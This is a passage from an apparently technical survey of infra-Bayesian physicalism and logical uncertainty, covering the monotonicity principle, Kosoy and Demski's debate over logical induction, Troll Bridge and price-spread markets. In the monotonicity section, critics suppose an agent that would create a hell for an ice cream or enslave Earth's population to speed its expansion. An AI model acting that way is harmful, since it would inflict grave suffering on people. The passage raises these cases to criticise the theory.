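If the hypothesis permits every probability for the output, the replacement does no harm and *w* can be as large as 1. Kosoy concludes that we can meaningfully ask whether the universe is running a program only if we have Knightian uncertainty about the program's output. Similarly, she holds that an agent must have Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour to consider what would happen if it acted differently.

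### The distant digit in a physicalist's beliefs

This requirement also restricts what a physicalist can believe about mathematics. If the world doesn't determine a computation's output, the hypothesis must allow every value that the world doesn't rule out. Ogren makes this one of the two conditions that define a hypothesis in the revised theory. He writes that a hypothesis cannot include the knowledge that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something computes 7 × 9.

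If nothing in the universe ever fixes the digit of π at position 10^100, the probability that it is a 7 therefore ranges from 0 to 1. A prior spread evenly over ten hypotheses, one for each value of the digit, would give a sharp 10%. But each hypothesis rules out nine values, so under each of them the world must be running the program that computes the digit. The agent can then assign 10% only if it is certain that something in the universe depends on this digit, which no computer will ever reach.

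A prior can also mix the two cases. Suppose the agent assigns a 20% probability to the world fixing the digit. If the world fixes it, the agent treats the ten values as equally likely; otherwise, the agent leaves the digit open. The lower probability of a 7 is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the upper probability is 0.02 + 0.8 = 0.82. The interval widens as the probability that the world fixes the digit falls. Ogren proved that a weighted mixture of hypotheses always meets the same condition, which rules out any cleverer way of averaging.

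A physicalist can still have partial knowledge. The set α might exclude the even answers to 7 × 9 and leave the odd ones open. It might also contain only computational universes in which P₁ and P₂ agree, without fixing the output of either. But the physicalist cannot regard one open value as more likely than another, which a 10% credence in a digit requires.

An agent can be highly confident in a general law before there is a proof. But if a hypothesis implies that a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, α can never contain an exception. The law then counts as a fact that the physical world reflects, even if nobody has run the program. Kosoy and Appel noticed that this seems to make "running" depend on what the agent assumes. Their suggested solution, which they have not formalized, is that the agent is part of the physical world, so the world does reflect the law once the agent has learned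 it.

### The monotonicity principle

In the original theory, an agent can be sure that the world is running a given program but can never be sure that it isn't, because a closer look might reveal some small feature of the world that depends on the program. An agent that prepares for the worst must therefore allow for the possibility that every harmful program is running undetected, which has a strange effect on its preferences.

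In an example of Kosoy's, a selfish agent cares about only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Let us make the red room pleasant and the green room a torment, and give each combination a loss, where higher is worse:

| The agent experiences | Loss we intend | Loss it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| neither room | 0.5 | 1 |
| the red room only | 0 | 0.6 |
| the green room only | 1 | 1 |
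| both rooms | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each figure in the last column is the highest intended loss among that combination of rooms and all combinations that add rooms to it. If the agent knows only that it experiences the red room, it must allow for the possibility that it also experiences the green room, so it acts on a loss of 0.6. If it does not know that it experiences either room, the worst possibility is that it experiences only the green one. As a result, the agent is indifferent between being tormented and never existing, and it would do nothing to stop somebody from adding a green room to its red one.

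The general rule, which Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*, is that running more programs can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, this makes death the worst possible outcome and means that extra copies of itself never do harm. The worst possible outcome for an agent with wider concerns is the destruction of everything it cares about.

Matolcsi (2023), in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, objects that such an agent acts as if no event had negative value, although most people think creating people who suffer is actively bad. He imagines an agent that would create a hell in exchange for an ice cream. He argues that the monotonicity principle follows from infra-Bayesianism in general under some reasonable extra assumptions, so the problem isn't specific to physicalism.

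Kosoy and Appel had already called the principle odd in 2021 and listed four possible responses. They thought it most likely that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but that humans are not perfect physicalists. The theory might also be flawed. Or perhaps nobody can be certain that death is the end, in which case people who prefer death to torment may expect something after death. The fourth response was to accept the principle and its consequences. When a reader asked how the theory could describe people, who easily imagine fates worse than death, Kosoy said that, in short, she didn't know.

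She replied to Matolcsi that the available universe is probably finite, so a hell would take up room that could have held something better, though she granted that this argument might be wrong. The argument does not cover cases where a little suffering now makes room for much more of value later. Matolcsi pointed out that the agent would still enslave Earth's population if that sped up its expansion into space.

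### A version without the principle

Kosoy's better answer was to change the theory. The new *conservative bridge transform*, which Ogren sets out with proofs, starts from the distributions in which the world runs as few programs as the hypothesis allows, and adds only what the definition of a hypothesis requires. A program therefore runs only if it has to. The agent in the example no longer has to allow for an unseen green room, so it can act on the losses we intended. The change left most of the machinery in place, at least for physicalism, although Matolcsi had thought that removing the principle would mean changing all of it.

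Under the new transform, however, learning more can lead an agent to a possibility it had already excluded, which could never happen under the original transform. In Ogren's counterexample there is one program, which prints 1 or 2, and a physical world with only one possible state. An agent with no information is certain that the world is not running the program. If it then learns that the output is 1, it becomes certain that the world is running the program.

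Kosoy and Appel considered a very similar repair in 2021, but rejected it for this reason and expected it to interfere with learning in some way. Nobody has shown whether it does, because physicalism still has no theory of learning, which Ogren calls its biggest gap. Kosoy expects part of the old principle to reappear in such a theory, since an agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that one isn't. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the original theory to physics, describes the framework as somewhat tentative.

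### Learning mathematics from random tests

Kosoy has proposed a definition of learning for the theory, which she now calls "formal computational realism". She found "physicalism" in the old name misleading because, on this view, a physical theory has no meaning without beliefs about computable mathematics.

In the proposed agent, a learner runs experiments on a simulator, which is a general-purpose computer, and then writes a program for a controller, which deals with the outside world. In general, no agent can learn physics safely, because the world contains traps. But an agent can run a calculation as often as it likes if the calculation has no side effects that matter. Kosoy therefore asks only that the agent learn computable mathematics, and then plan using its prior beliefs about the physical world. She has defined what such an agent should achieve, but has not proved that any algorithm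 achieves it.

Her proposal requires the learner to choose some of its experiments at random. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about outputs, and if it tested a predictable list of inputs, the worst case would be a program that follows the pattern on exactly those inputs and nowhere else. Tests on a fixed list would then teach it nothing about any other input. Suppose instead that it draws 1,000 inputs at random from a million. If the pattern fails for 1% of the million, the chance that all 1,000 tests miss every exception is

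$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004.$$

A clean run is therefore strong evidence that the pattern holds for nearly all of the million inputs.

Random tests can give this kind of evidence only about inputs the agent can run. The sample could include the first million digits of π but not the digit at position 10^100, which in the worst case is unrelated to them. A hypothesis in the agent's prior could connect that digit to the earlier ones, but no experiment would ever test the connection. Kosoy's definition accounts for this limit. How hard a hypothesis is to learn should depend partly on the computing resources needed to test it, and the agent need not learn anything about programs that never halt.

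A logical inductor's prices for unpredictable digits tend to 10% as the digits get more distant. Its traders can profit from a frequency without any guarantee about the next digit, whereas an agent that prepares for the worst case bets only when it has some guarantee.

### Sentences as sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesian logic is a language for writing hypotheses, in which each sentence stands for a convex set of distributions. "φ and ψ" stands for the set of distributions in both φ's set and ψ's, and "φ or ψ" stands for the smallest convex set that contains both sets. φ entails ψ if every distribution in φ's set is also in ψ's. The simplest version has no "not" or "if".

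If the only question is whether a digit is a 7, each distribution is just a probability *p* that it is. The conjunction of the sentences "*p* is at least 0.05" and "*p* is at most 0.15" stands for the interval from 0.05 to 0.15. It entails "*p* is at most 0.2", because that interval lies inside the interval from 0 to 0.2.

Joining two sentences with "or" gives the smallest convex set that contains both of their sets of distributions. Let S be "the digit is certainly a 7", which means *p* = 1, and N be "the digit is certainly not a 7", which means *p* = 0. Then "S or N" allows the whole interval from 0 to 1, so it places no restriction on *p*. Now let F be "*p* = 1/2". Every distribution in F is also in "S or N", so "F and (S or N)" is the same as F. But no distribution satisfies "F and S", and none satisfies "F and N", so "(F and S) or (F and N)" is empty. In classical logic, "F and (S or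 N)" is always equivalent to "(F and S) or (F and N)". Here they differ, as they can in quantum logic, where sentences stand for subspaces instead of sets of distributions.

Someone who has not calculated a digit of π knows that it either is or isn't a 7, and that no chance is involved. We would naturally write this as "S or N", but that sentence also allows the digit to depend on a coin toss. It therefore expresses ignorance of the digit, but not the knowledge that the digit is already fixed.

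Kosoy's full version adds quantifiers, and predicates that can apply to other predicates. An agent could write its hypotheses about the environment as formulas and give shorter formulas more prior weight, much as Solomonoff induction does with programs. Kosoy would let formulas include abbreviations, because writing out repeated expressions in full can make a formula exponentially longer. She hopes this approach will combine deduction with learning from experience. She warned in her draft that the definitions might have flaws, and later found that "and" and "for all" break a continuity requirement except on finite sets. She has only guesses and conjectures about how hard it is for a computer to decide entailment.

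The draft does not explain how an agent should treat entailments that it has not yet checked. Entailment is a relation between sets, and it holds or fails whether or not anybody has checked it. If we count every entailment, an agent whose axioms settle the digit at position 10^100 knows that digit from the start, so it is logically omniscient again. If we count only the entailments that the agent has verified, the logic does not specify how confident it should be in the others or how it should learn from the verified ones. The agent could treat the remaining questions as programs to run on its computer, but its beliefs about their outputs would then have to come from Turing reinforcement learning, which still lacks a theorem.

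## Two standards of rational belief and the proposal for a market with price spreads

Kosoy expects Turing reinforcement learning, in which an agent treats the outputs of programs as observations, to supply the theory of mathematical belief that infra-Bayesianism lacks. Abram Demski doubts that it can replace everything logical induction offers. They argued about this in the comments on Demski's post about counterfactuals (what would happen if an agent took an action it does not take). MIRI announced the post in its April 2021 newsletter.

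The underlying disagreement is about what makes a belief rational. Demski considers beliefs acceptable if no trader in some class can exploit them through bets, while Kosoy considers them acceptable if an agent that acts on them does well, as measured by regret.

### Beliefs that change without an observation

Demski's standard allows for *radical probabilism*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's view. Jeffrey rejected the classical Bayesian doctrine that only learning something for certain can justify a change of belief. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* explains that he thought conditioning was appropriate only when someone becomes certain of a proposition and their conditional beliefs stay the same.

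Suppose a mathematician is 60% sure of a lemma. She gives a theorem probability 90% if the lemma is true and 20% if it is false, so her credence in the theorem is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. She sleeps on it and wakes up 80% sure of the lemma, though she can't name anything she has learned. If her conditional beliefs have not changed, her credence in the theorem rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Her conditional probability of 90% might also change overnight, and radical probabilism permits both kinds of change.

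If she knew in the evening that she would wake up 80% sure, a bookmaker could still exploit her by buying a bet on the lemma from her for 60 cents and selling it back in the morning for 80. To avoid this, her credence today must equal the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Her 60% would be fine if she thought she had an even chance of waking up 80% or 40% sure. Bas van Fraassen called a rule of this kind the reflection principle, and Brian Skyrms generalized it. The rule covers only changes that she regards as the result of sound thinking, so she need not defer to what she would believe after a blow to the head.

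The standard also has to specify which bookmakers count. Traditionally, the bookmaker knows the agent's beliefs but not the outcomes or the agent's future beliefs, and must be certain to profit. Demski points out that this makes little sense for mathematics, where both the outcomes and the future beliefs may follow from what everybody already knows. Logical induction instead limits the traders' computing time and rules out only unlimited profits.

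### Bets that nobody can offer

Kosoy asked why an agent should care about being exploitable through trades that its environment and goals rule out. In her view, standards for belief should come from standards for action.

Her objection is strongest for sentences that the axioms never settle. If the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ on its own, a trader can exploit low prices for φ and ψ even though neither share ever pays out. An agent whose rewards don't depend on φ or ψ loses nothing by mispricing them.

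Demski accepted this as a weakness and said that he would welcome a formal link to more practical criteria. He replied that arguments about exploitation have been very productive, because they imply many properties that seem desirable for other reasons. The logical induction criterion supports this defence, since it implies ten requirements that earlier writers had proposed. This shows that the criterion captures what people wanted from mathematical beliefs, but it does not show that an agent needs all of it.

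He also sees an advantage in what a market learns. A logical inductor learns every pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner is sure to benefit only from the most useful of the partial models that are true. Demski left open how far this advantage carries over to decisions, but he sketched one case. An agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can predict which mixture of moves it will choose but not the random draw from that mixture. A win earns 1 point and a loss costs 1:

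- If the agent always plays rock, it loses 1 point a round.
- If it mixes rock and paper equally, the opponent plays paper, and the agent loses half a point a round on average.
- If it plays each move a third of the time, it breaks even whatever the opponent does.

A trader could bet that, in the long run, no option will do better than equal thirds. If the trader loses money, the opponent must be playing badly, to the agent's benefit. If the trader makes money, its bets move the prices until the agent chooses equal thirds. Demski offered this as a possible route to a proof.

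Another of Demski's examples, Newcomb's problem again, counts against the market. The agent sees a dollar and a closed box in which a predictor may have put 10 dollars. Demski imagined a logical inductor that also prices sentences about what each action *would* pay. Some traders bet that the agent's choice can't affect the contents of the box, so taking the visible dollar as well always adds a dollar. Others bet that leaving the visible dollar pays 10 dollars and taking it pays 1.

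Suppose the first view dominates the market, and the agent happens to leave the dollar and receives 10. Market prices then imply that taking the dollar too would have paid 11. The agent didn't take it, so no payout ever contradicts those prices, and traders who bet on a payoff of 1 probably never get their money back. The prices may therefore favor the worse action forever, although Demski listed this as something still to be checked. In such a market, a belief can be safe from exploitation and still cost the agent 9 dollars a round. One possible remedy is a conditional bet, which refunds the stake if the agent doesn't take the action.

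### Thought as hidden evidence

Kosoy's answer to radical probabilism is that changing one's mind through thought is ordinary updating on evidence that an observer doesn't see. The mathematician's odds on the lemma went from 3:2 to 4:1 in favour. Bayes' rule gives the same change if she saw evidence that had an 80% chance of appearing if the lemma is true and a 30% chance if it is false, because 1.5 × 0.8/0.3 = 4. In Turing reinforcement learning, the agent does receive such evidence, as outputs from its computer. Someone who looked only at the agent's beliefs about the outside world would see them change for no apparent reason.

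Demski agreed that one can describe the changes this way. Almost any change of credence, except a rise from zero, is a Bayesian update on *some* imaginary evidence, so the description rules out very little. It also fits a reasoner whose credence in the lemma swings between 60% and 80% every day, with evidence for the lemma one night and equally strong evidence against it the next. The logical induction criterion excludes this reasoner, because a trader who bought at 60 cents and sold at 80 would make unlimited profits.

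A Turing reinforcement learner is constrained by more than imaginary evidence, because its prior assigns probabilities, or sets of probabilities, to real outputs. Demski objects that the theory then has to model the computations explicitly and prescribe one rule for updating on them. He prefers a standard that treats the source of new beliefs as a black box and judges only the resulting beliefs. A logical inductor can use any internal method, as long as no efficient trader exploits its prices.

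He asked whether Kosoy's framework could at least imitate every reasoner of this more general kind. An agent could run the other reasoner as a program and adopt a partial model that assumes the program's output is correct. Kosoy was fairly sure this would always work but gave no proof. She added that an agent whose hypotheses were all opaque programs would need a lot of data and computing time, so it would do better to combine such programs with hypotheses whose structure it can use.

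Demski then raised a difficulty for both theories. In practice, machine learning searches for a good model and usually finds only an approximately good one. Not knowing what a longer search would have found is a form of logical uncertainty. He wanted a regret guarantee for agents that cannot carry out the full update. Kosoy hopes to find efficient algorithms with such guarantees for a class of hypotheses small enough to handle but rich enough to be useful. At the time she could only speculate about what this class might be.

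### Troll Bridge

In the *Troll Bridge* problem, an agent gains 10 points if it crosses a bridge safely and nothing if it stays put. If the agent crosses only because its axioms are inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10 points. We assume the axioms are consistent, so crossing looks safe.

Consider an agent that judges an action by what its axioms prove would follow from it. To keep such proofs meaningful, it also has a rule that if it ever proves it won't take an action, it takes that action at once. This agent refuses to cross, for the following reason:

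1. Suppose the axioms prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. The agent would then cross only if it had also proved that crossing leads to something better, or that it won't cross. In both cases the axioms prove that it won't cross. If it crosses anyway, they have proved something false about a finite calculation, so they are inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.

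The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if its axioms prove that crossing is bad, then crossing is bad. Löb's theorem states that a system which proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. So the agent proves that crossing leads to −10, and doesn't cross.

That theorem is about one design of agent. Demski holds that a Bayesian that chooses by conditional probabilities makes the same mistake if it *respects logic*, meaning that it gives probability 1 to what it has proved and 0 to what it has refuted. He proposes keeping an agent's estimate of what an action would cause separate from its conditional expectation. He argues that the two must agree in reality, since otherwise a bookmaker can profit from the difference, but that they may differ inside the hypothetical reasoning of step 2. An agent could then have a proof that crossing is bad and still cross for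 a good reason, so the argument fails. Demski had not constructed an agent that does this in general. MIRI also listed a critique by Alex Mennen of one of the proposal's core arguments.

Demski said that infra-Bayesian agents don't respect logic in this sense, and that it is unclear how to make them do so. Kosoy asked for a concrete problem in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail as a result. Demski replied that he wasn't claiming it would fail, only that it may be impossible to pose the problem to such an agent in an interesting form.

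The obvious version of the problem for an agent that learns from rewards has a troll who punishes crossings made only as experiments. An agent that starts out optimistic crosses for the reward and gets it each time, while a pessimistic one crosses only to experiment and is punished each time. The outcome therefore depends on the agent's starting beliefs, whereas in the original problem no starting beliefs help. The troll could instead punish every crossing that lacks a record of earlier successes, but then no agent could ever cross safely, so refusing to cross would be sensible.

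Demski thinks infra-Bayesian agents may well handle Troll Bridge, by discarding any hypothesis that leads to bad choices in it. He wants an explanation of the correct reasoning, because a very capable learner presumably reasons logically internally, even if logic is not part of its learning rule. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic (the logic of provability and necessity), but did not know what the result would be. No failure has been found by Kosoy's standard, but the theory does not meet Demski's because it does not explain how to reason in a case where proofs guide action.

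### The button that someone must press eventually

The *procrastination paradox* concerns an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. Every day the agent can reason that it will press the button tomorrow, so it may never press it.

Demski argued that an agent based on logical induction would not put off pressing the button forever. The agent prices the sentence "someone presses the button at some time", conditional on each action it could take today, and picks the action with the higher price. If it presses today, the sentence is true, so that conditional price should approach a dollar. Suppose the agent waits forever. Then "nobody ever presses the button" is true, so the axioms cannot refute it, and a logical inductor's price for such a sentence has a limit above zero. If the limit is 5 cents, the price conditional on waiting is eventually about 95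 cents and the price conditional on pressing is about a dollar, so the agent presses the button, which contradicts the assumption that it waits forever.

The weak step is the price conditional on pressing. If the agent never presses, the market becomes almost certain each day that the agent won't press that day. A conditional price is the ratio of two prices, and here both are close to zero, so errors that would normally be negligible can distort it. Garrabrant and colleagues had not proved that prices conditional on untaken actions are sensible. Demski presented his argument as a reason to expect success, and Kosoy replied that she would like to see a rigorous theorem.

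She also questioned whether a theory of rationality has to accommodate this goal. No finite record can show that the goal has failed, because somebody might still press the button later. Kosoy is sceptical of goals that refer to an unlimited future in this way. The problem disappears with the discounted rewards that learning theorists normally use. If success loses 1% of its value with each day of delay, pressing today is worth 1 and pressing tomorrow 0.99, so the agent presses today. But this agent cares about *when* someone presses the button, which is a different goal.

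Demski thinks human values might resemble the original goal. He sees them as the end point of philosophical reflection, which a program might approach without ever being able to tell that it had arrived. Kosoy can also imagine that people's values are more or less fixed and that reflection is partly a show for others. She gives more weight to abstract arguments about rational agents than to claims about human nature, and said a theory with all the advantages of infra-Bayesianism and a wider range of goals would convince her. Demski conceded that logical induction is not that theory, but he suspected that a broader theory contains both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism.

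### A market with two prices

For the broader theory, he suggested a market that quotes separate buying and selling prices, like the lower and upper expectations of a credal set. Prices that can change through thought alone would come from logical induction, and the gap between buying and selling prices would come from infra-Bayesianism. He wasn't sure what formalism could unite the two.

*Imprecise Probability I* treats the gap between the buying and selling prices as a measure of how adversarial a situation is. In real markets, the gap for a company's shares widens before the company reports its earnings, because anyone eager to trade may know something that other traders do not. The post also considers bets that may never be settled. Suppose a reasoner gives a conjecture a 40% chance of being proved, a 40% chance of being refuted and a 20% chance of remaining open forever. If a share pays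 $1 only once its statement is proved, a share in the conjecture and a share in its negation are together worth 80 cents. The reasoner could then buy the conjecture at 40 cents and sell it at 60.

A criterion based on this suggestion would have to specify who may trade. If the traders are the same as in logical induction, the reasoner doesn't need a gap between its buying and selling prices, because Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a market with single prices can avoid exploitation by these traders. Adding a gap doesn't make the reasoner exploitable either. Suppose a logical inductor lowered every buying price by 10 cents and raised every selling price by 10 cents, stopping at zero and a dollar. Any trader who exploited the new market could place the same orders in the old one and do at least as well, so no efficient trader can exploit the new market.

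The answer changes if traders may switch abruptly from buying to selling as prices move, which logical induction forbids. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when the midpoint of its own two prices today is below 50 cents. A trader who sees the prices knows whether it is true. If the midpoint is below 50 cents, the trader buys a share worth a dollar for less than a dollar. If the midpoint is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, and the trader sells a worthless share for whatever the reasoner will pay. The reasoner can avoid a loss only by buying at zero and selling at a dollar.

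Such traders are more like the environments that worry Kosoy. An agent also acts abruptly, since it either buys a share or doesn't. An adversary took advantage of this by reading the prediction that Kosoy's 2017 forecaster made for a free bit and then choosing the opposite bit.

Safety alone, however, would let the reasoner quote zero and a dollar for every unsettled sentence. A rule that simply demanded the narrowest safe gap would, with the traders of logical induction, lead straight back to single prices. A more promising condition comes from incomplete models. Let $b_n(f)$ be the buying price on day *n* of a payoff *f*, and let $M_n$ be an incomplete model updated on the observations so far. For every model on some list that the environment satisfies, and every suitable sequence of payoffs $f_n$, the criterion could require that

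$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\big(b_n(f_n)-\underline{E}_{M_n}(f_n)\big)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The reasoner eventually pays at least what any true model guarantees, minus an error that shrinks to zero. In the example of the copied bits, its buying price for a bet that the two bits match would rise to a dollar. For the first bit of each pair, its buying price could stay at zero and its selling price at a dollar, unless another true model constrains that bit further.

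This condition is too weak for mathematics. The digits of π do not satisfy a model in which each digit has a 10% chance of being a 7, so nothing would force the gap for a distant digit to narrow. Yet a narrow gap might be safe. If no efficient trader can predict the digits, a reasoner who buys at 9 cents and sells at 11 cents a share that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 gains about a cent a share on average from anyone who trades.

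The criterion could require such prices by replacing "the environment satisfies the model" with "no permitted trader makes unlimited profits by betting against the model". The reasoner might learn which models qualify by risking a small budget on narrower prices and widening them again if it loses the money. Prices for unpredictable digits would then approach 10 cents, while the gap between prices would stay wide for a bit that an adversary chooses by some simple rule after seeing them. Nobody has proved that a computable market can do all this.

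A result about automated prediction markets suggests that narrowing the gap between buying and selling prices may mean giving up another desirable property. No market maker that sets its prices using only the history of trades can, at the same time, limit its losses, rule out risk-free profits, handle larger trades as activity grows, narrow the gap, and guarantee that a purchase never makes the same purchase cheaper the next time. Buying is a sign that the price should rise, but more trade also narrows the gap, which pulls the market maker's selling price down. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a reasoner that also sees new proofs, though its designer would face a similar tension.

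No one appears to have constructed the market that Demski suggested. The most similar published market is the one behind Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds, but it produces a single estimate instead of separate buying and selling prices, and it does not price mathematical sentences.

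## The argument that sets of probabilities only move the difficulty

A market with separate buying and selling prices would still have to calculate both prices, and a credal set is no use to a reasoner who cannot work out what it implies. This suggests an objection to using sets of probabilities for uncertainty about mathematics:

1. Reasoners are uncertain about mathematics because they have limited time and computing power.
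2. A reasoner who uses sets of probabilities must choose the sets and calculate worst cases over them.
3. Both tasks are mathematical problems, and a limited reasoner may be unable to solve them.
4. So ignorance of mathematics returns one level up, as ignorance about the sets.

A reader's review, published with Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction to infra-Bayesianism, comes close to making this argument. The reviewer liked not having to put a probability on everything, but objected that the theory still relies on physically impossible steps, such as operating over all possible hypotheses and searching all possibilities for the worst case.

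Kosoy accepts the argument's starting point. In her interview on AXRP (2021), she described non-realizability as the problem of logical uncertainty in different words, because an agent with limited computing power can't describe the world exactly. Someone can face logical uncertainty without non-realizability, for example by knowing exactly which program controls a machine but lacking the time to run it. But if the sets are meant to help reasoners with limited computing power, a theory that only an unlimited reasoner could use would fail to do that.

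Sharp probabilities have the same problem. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* notes that there is good reason to believe bounded agents cannot follow the rules of ordinary Bayesianism either. The objection therefore favours sharp probabilities only if sets are harder to work with, and sometimes they are easier. For example, a very short program can describe the copying model even if no program can compute the free bits, and the lowest expected value of a bet on a match is obvious.

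### Too wide or too narrow

Choosing a set is harder when the pattern is less clear-cut. Take again the offer of 1,000 shares at 80 cents each, which pay a dollar for every one of the next 1,000 digits of π that is not a 7, and let the agent's hypothesis limit the number of sevens in any block of 1,000 digits. The last column assumes that the digits behave like random draws:

| Limit on sevens | Guaranteed result of buying all the shares | How often a block breaks the limit |
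|---|---|---|
| 250 | loss of 50 dollars | practically never |
| 150 | profit of 50 dollars | about once in 3.5 million blocks |
| 90 | profit of 110 dollars | about 84% of the time |

With the widest set, the agent declines a good offer, and with the narrowest it relies on a guarantee that usually fails. The middle set seems sensible, but whether it holds for the next ten billion digits is itself a question about π. If the digits behave like random draws, about three blocks will violate it, and the agent could find out only by calculating the digits.

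However, the agent doesn't have to answer that question before it acts. It can include many limits in its list of hypotheses, along with rules that allow a few exceptions. Regret bounds cover every true hypothesis on the list, whether or not the agent can prove it, so the list only has to contain one that is useful. But a longer list takes longer to learn from and more computing time to use.

The agent also does not always have to work out every worst case. In the comments on the introduction, a reader objected to evaluating every possibility. Someone choosing between slot machines, for example, should be able to ignore the chance that a meteor will come through the ceiling. The reply was that the theory already permits this if the agent gives, say, 95% probability to the ordinary game and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is death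 whichever machine the agent chooses, so it does not affect the choice. If the machines guarantee 40 and 30 cents in the ordinary game, and death counts as zero, their values fall to 38 and 28.5 cents, and the first is still better.

This shortcut has limits. The reader pointed out that some actions, such as saying goodbye to one's family, might still be worth something if the meteor came. Before an agent can ignore a hypothesis, it also has to know the worst case is about the same for every action. This is obvious for a meteor but may be hard to prove for a complicated program.

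### Norton's criticism

Some philosophers doubt that sets of probabilities are the right tool for representing ignorance. Norton argues in *Why Not Bayes* that any method of learning from evidence, including the rules of probability, must rule out something that logic allows. The method therefore works only where the facts fit that restriction.

Norton's simplest example of a case that probabilities don't fit is complete ignorance. In an example from John Maynard Keynes, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. Treating the three alike gives France a probability of 1/3. But Ireland and Great Britain together make up the British Isles, and treating France and the British Isles alike gives France 1/2. Norton concludes that support for these claims isn't a probability. He would give every claim that is neither certain nor impossible the same value, *I*, for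 ignorance or indifference.

In his view, people who replace the single distribution with a set are using probabilities to imitate a logic that isn't probabilistic, which hides the fact that they have reached the limits of probability. The sets are inadequate if they imitate that logic poorly and unnecessary if they imitate it well. Each extension of the theory will eventually run into another case it doesn't fit.

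The best answer is that sets can do things that a single distribution and the value *I* cannot. In *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, Benétreau-Dupin (2014) replies to Norton's earlier papers with sets of nearly ignorant opinions. One of his example sets has three members, each giving probability 0.9 to a different one of three possibilities and 0.05 to each of the other two. Applied to Keynes's three countries, this set doesn't favour any of them, and it doesn't imply that each is improbable, as a uniform distribution does.

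Unlike the value *I*, the set contains numbers that evidence can change. If we learn something that is 20 times as probable for a Frenchman as for anyone else, the lowest probability of France rises from 0.05 to 0.51 and the highest from 0.9 to 0.99. The set is not perfectly neutral, since its probabilities initially range from 0.05 to 0.9 for France and from 0.1 to 0.95 for the British Isles. Benétreau-Dupin accepts some departure from complete ignorance, because evidence could never change a set that represented complete ignorance.

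Sets can also represent knowledge and ignorance together. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red is exactly 1/3, while the probability of blue can be anything up to 2/3. A single distribution would have to assign blue an exact probability, and a logic with only the values "impossible", "*I*" and "certain" cannot express the 1/3. Norton allows that sets are appropriate where the facts are too weak to justify a single distribution. He objects to the claim that some version of probability theory works everywhere. An infra-Bayesian guarantee is not a claim of that kind, because it explicitly depends on the environment satisfying a hypothesis on the agent's list.

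His criticism is more damaging for a single unproved statement. A proof that a program prints 0, 1 or 2 justifies a set that allows exactly those outputs, but no known fact about the digit of π at position 10^100 justifies a probability interval from 9% to 11% instead of one from 5% to 20%.

### Finding a price that no gambler can beat

Once a reasoner has its hypotheses, it has to calculate with them. Kosoy's 2017 forecaster must find a fixed point, a forecast at which its pool of gamblers has nothing to gain. In an informal note, she warned that this seems intractable even for a modest number of gamblers whose strategies are easy to compute. Bayesian inference with a modest number of easily computed hypotheses is fast by comparison.

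Her reason is that fixed-point problems are often *PPAD-equivalent*, meaning that they are as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution must exist but may be hard to find. Solving one is like looking for the end of a path through a maze of one-way corridors, where every room has at most one way in and one way out. The path starts in a room with a way out and no way in. It cannot loop back and the maze is finite, so it must end somewhere, but it may pass through an astronomical number of rooms first. Most computer scientists doubt that an efficient general method exists for PPAD-equivalent problems.

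Kosoy avoids this by restricting the gamblers. Suppose the only question is whether the next bit will be a 1, and let *p* be the price of a share that pays a dollar if it is. A gambler is *convex* if its demand for shares at price *p* is $-g'(p)$ for some convex (bowl-shaped) function *g*. The forecaster only has to find the price between 0 and 1 inclusive that minimizes *g*. If that price is strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there is zero and the gambler doesn't trade. If it is 1, the gambler may buy, but only at a full dollar, and if it is 0, the gambler may sell, but only for nothing, so it can't profit in either case.

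For a worked case, let one gambler believe that the chance of a 1 is between 30% and 70%, and another that it is at least 80%. For each, let *g* be half the squared distance from *p* to the permitted range. Between 0.7 and 0.8, the sum of the two functions and its slope are

$$g(p)=\tfrac12(p-0.7)^2+\tfrac12(0.8-p)^2,\qquad g'(p)=2p-1.5.$$

The slope is zero at *p* = 0.75, where the first gambler sells 0.05 shares and the second buys 0.05. If the first has three times the second's weight, the price is 0.725. If the second believed only that the chance is at least 60%, the two ranges would overlap, and any price from 0.6 to 0.7 would satisfy both.

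Convexity isn't needed for a single price, because repeatedly halving the interval locates a suitable price for any continuous demand. It helps when there are several prices. Suppose a gambler's demand for share A is $p_B-\tfrac12$ and its demand for share B is $\tfrac12-p_A$. If we keep adjusting each price in the direction of the demand, the two prices circle around 50 cents and never settle there. This gambler's demand can't be the downhill slope of any function, because a walk round the circle would then go downhill all the way and still end at its starting height. With convex gamblers, the same adjustments lead to a minimum if the steps are small enough. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so a single search can handle the whole pool, using the efficient and well-understood methods of convex optimization.

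Kosoy thinks that gamblers for incomplete models probably belong to this class, because the distance from a forecast to a convex set is a convex function of the forecast. The distance function has sharp corners that would need smoothing, and she did not prove that the method still works with the limits on gamblers' budgets. Even an efficient search would also be slow for a full forecast of 30 bits, which has more than a billion variables, one for the probability of each sequence.

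Still, this result counts against the objection. The fixed-point problem comes from allowing gamblers of every kind, as logical induction does with its efficient traders, and it may be easier to solve when the hypotheses are convex sets.

### Deciding what follows from what

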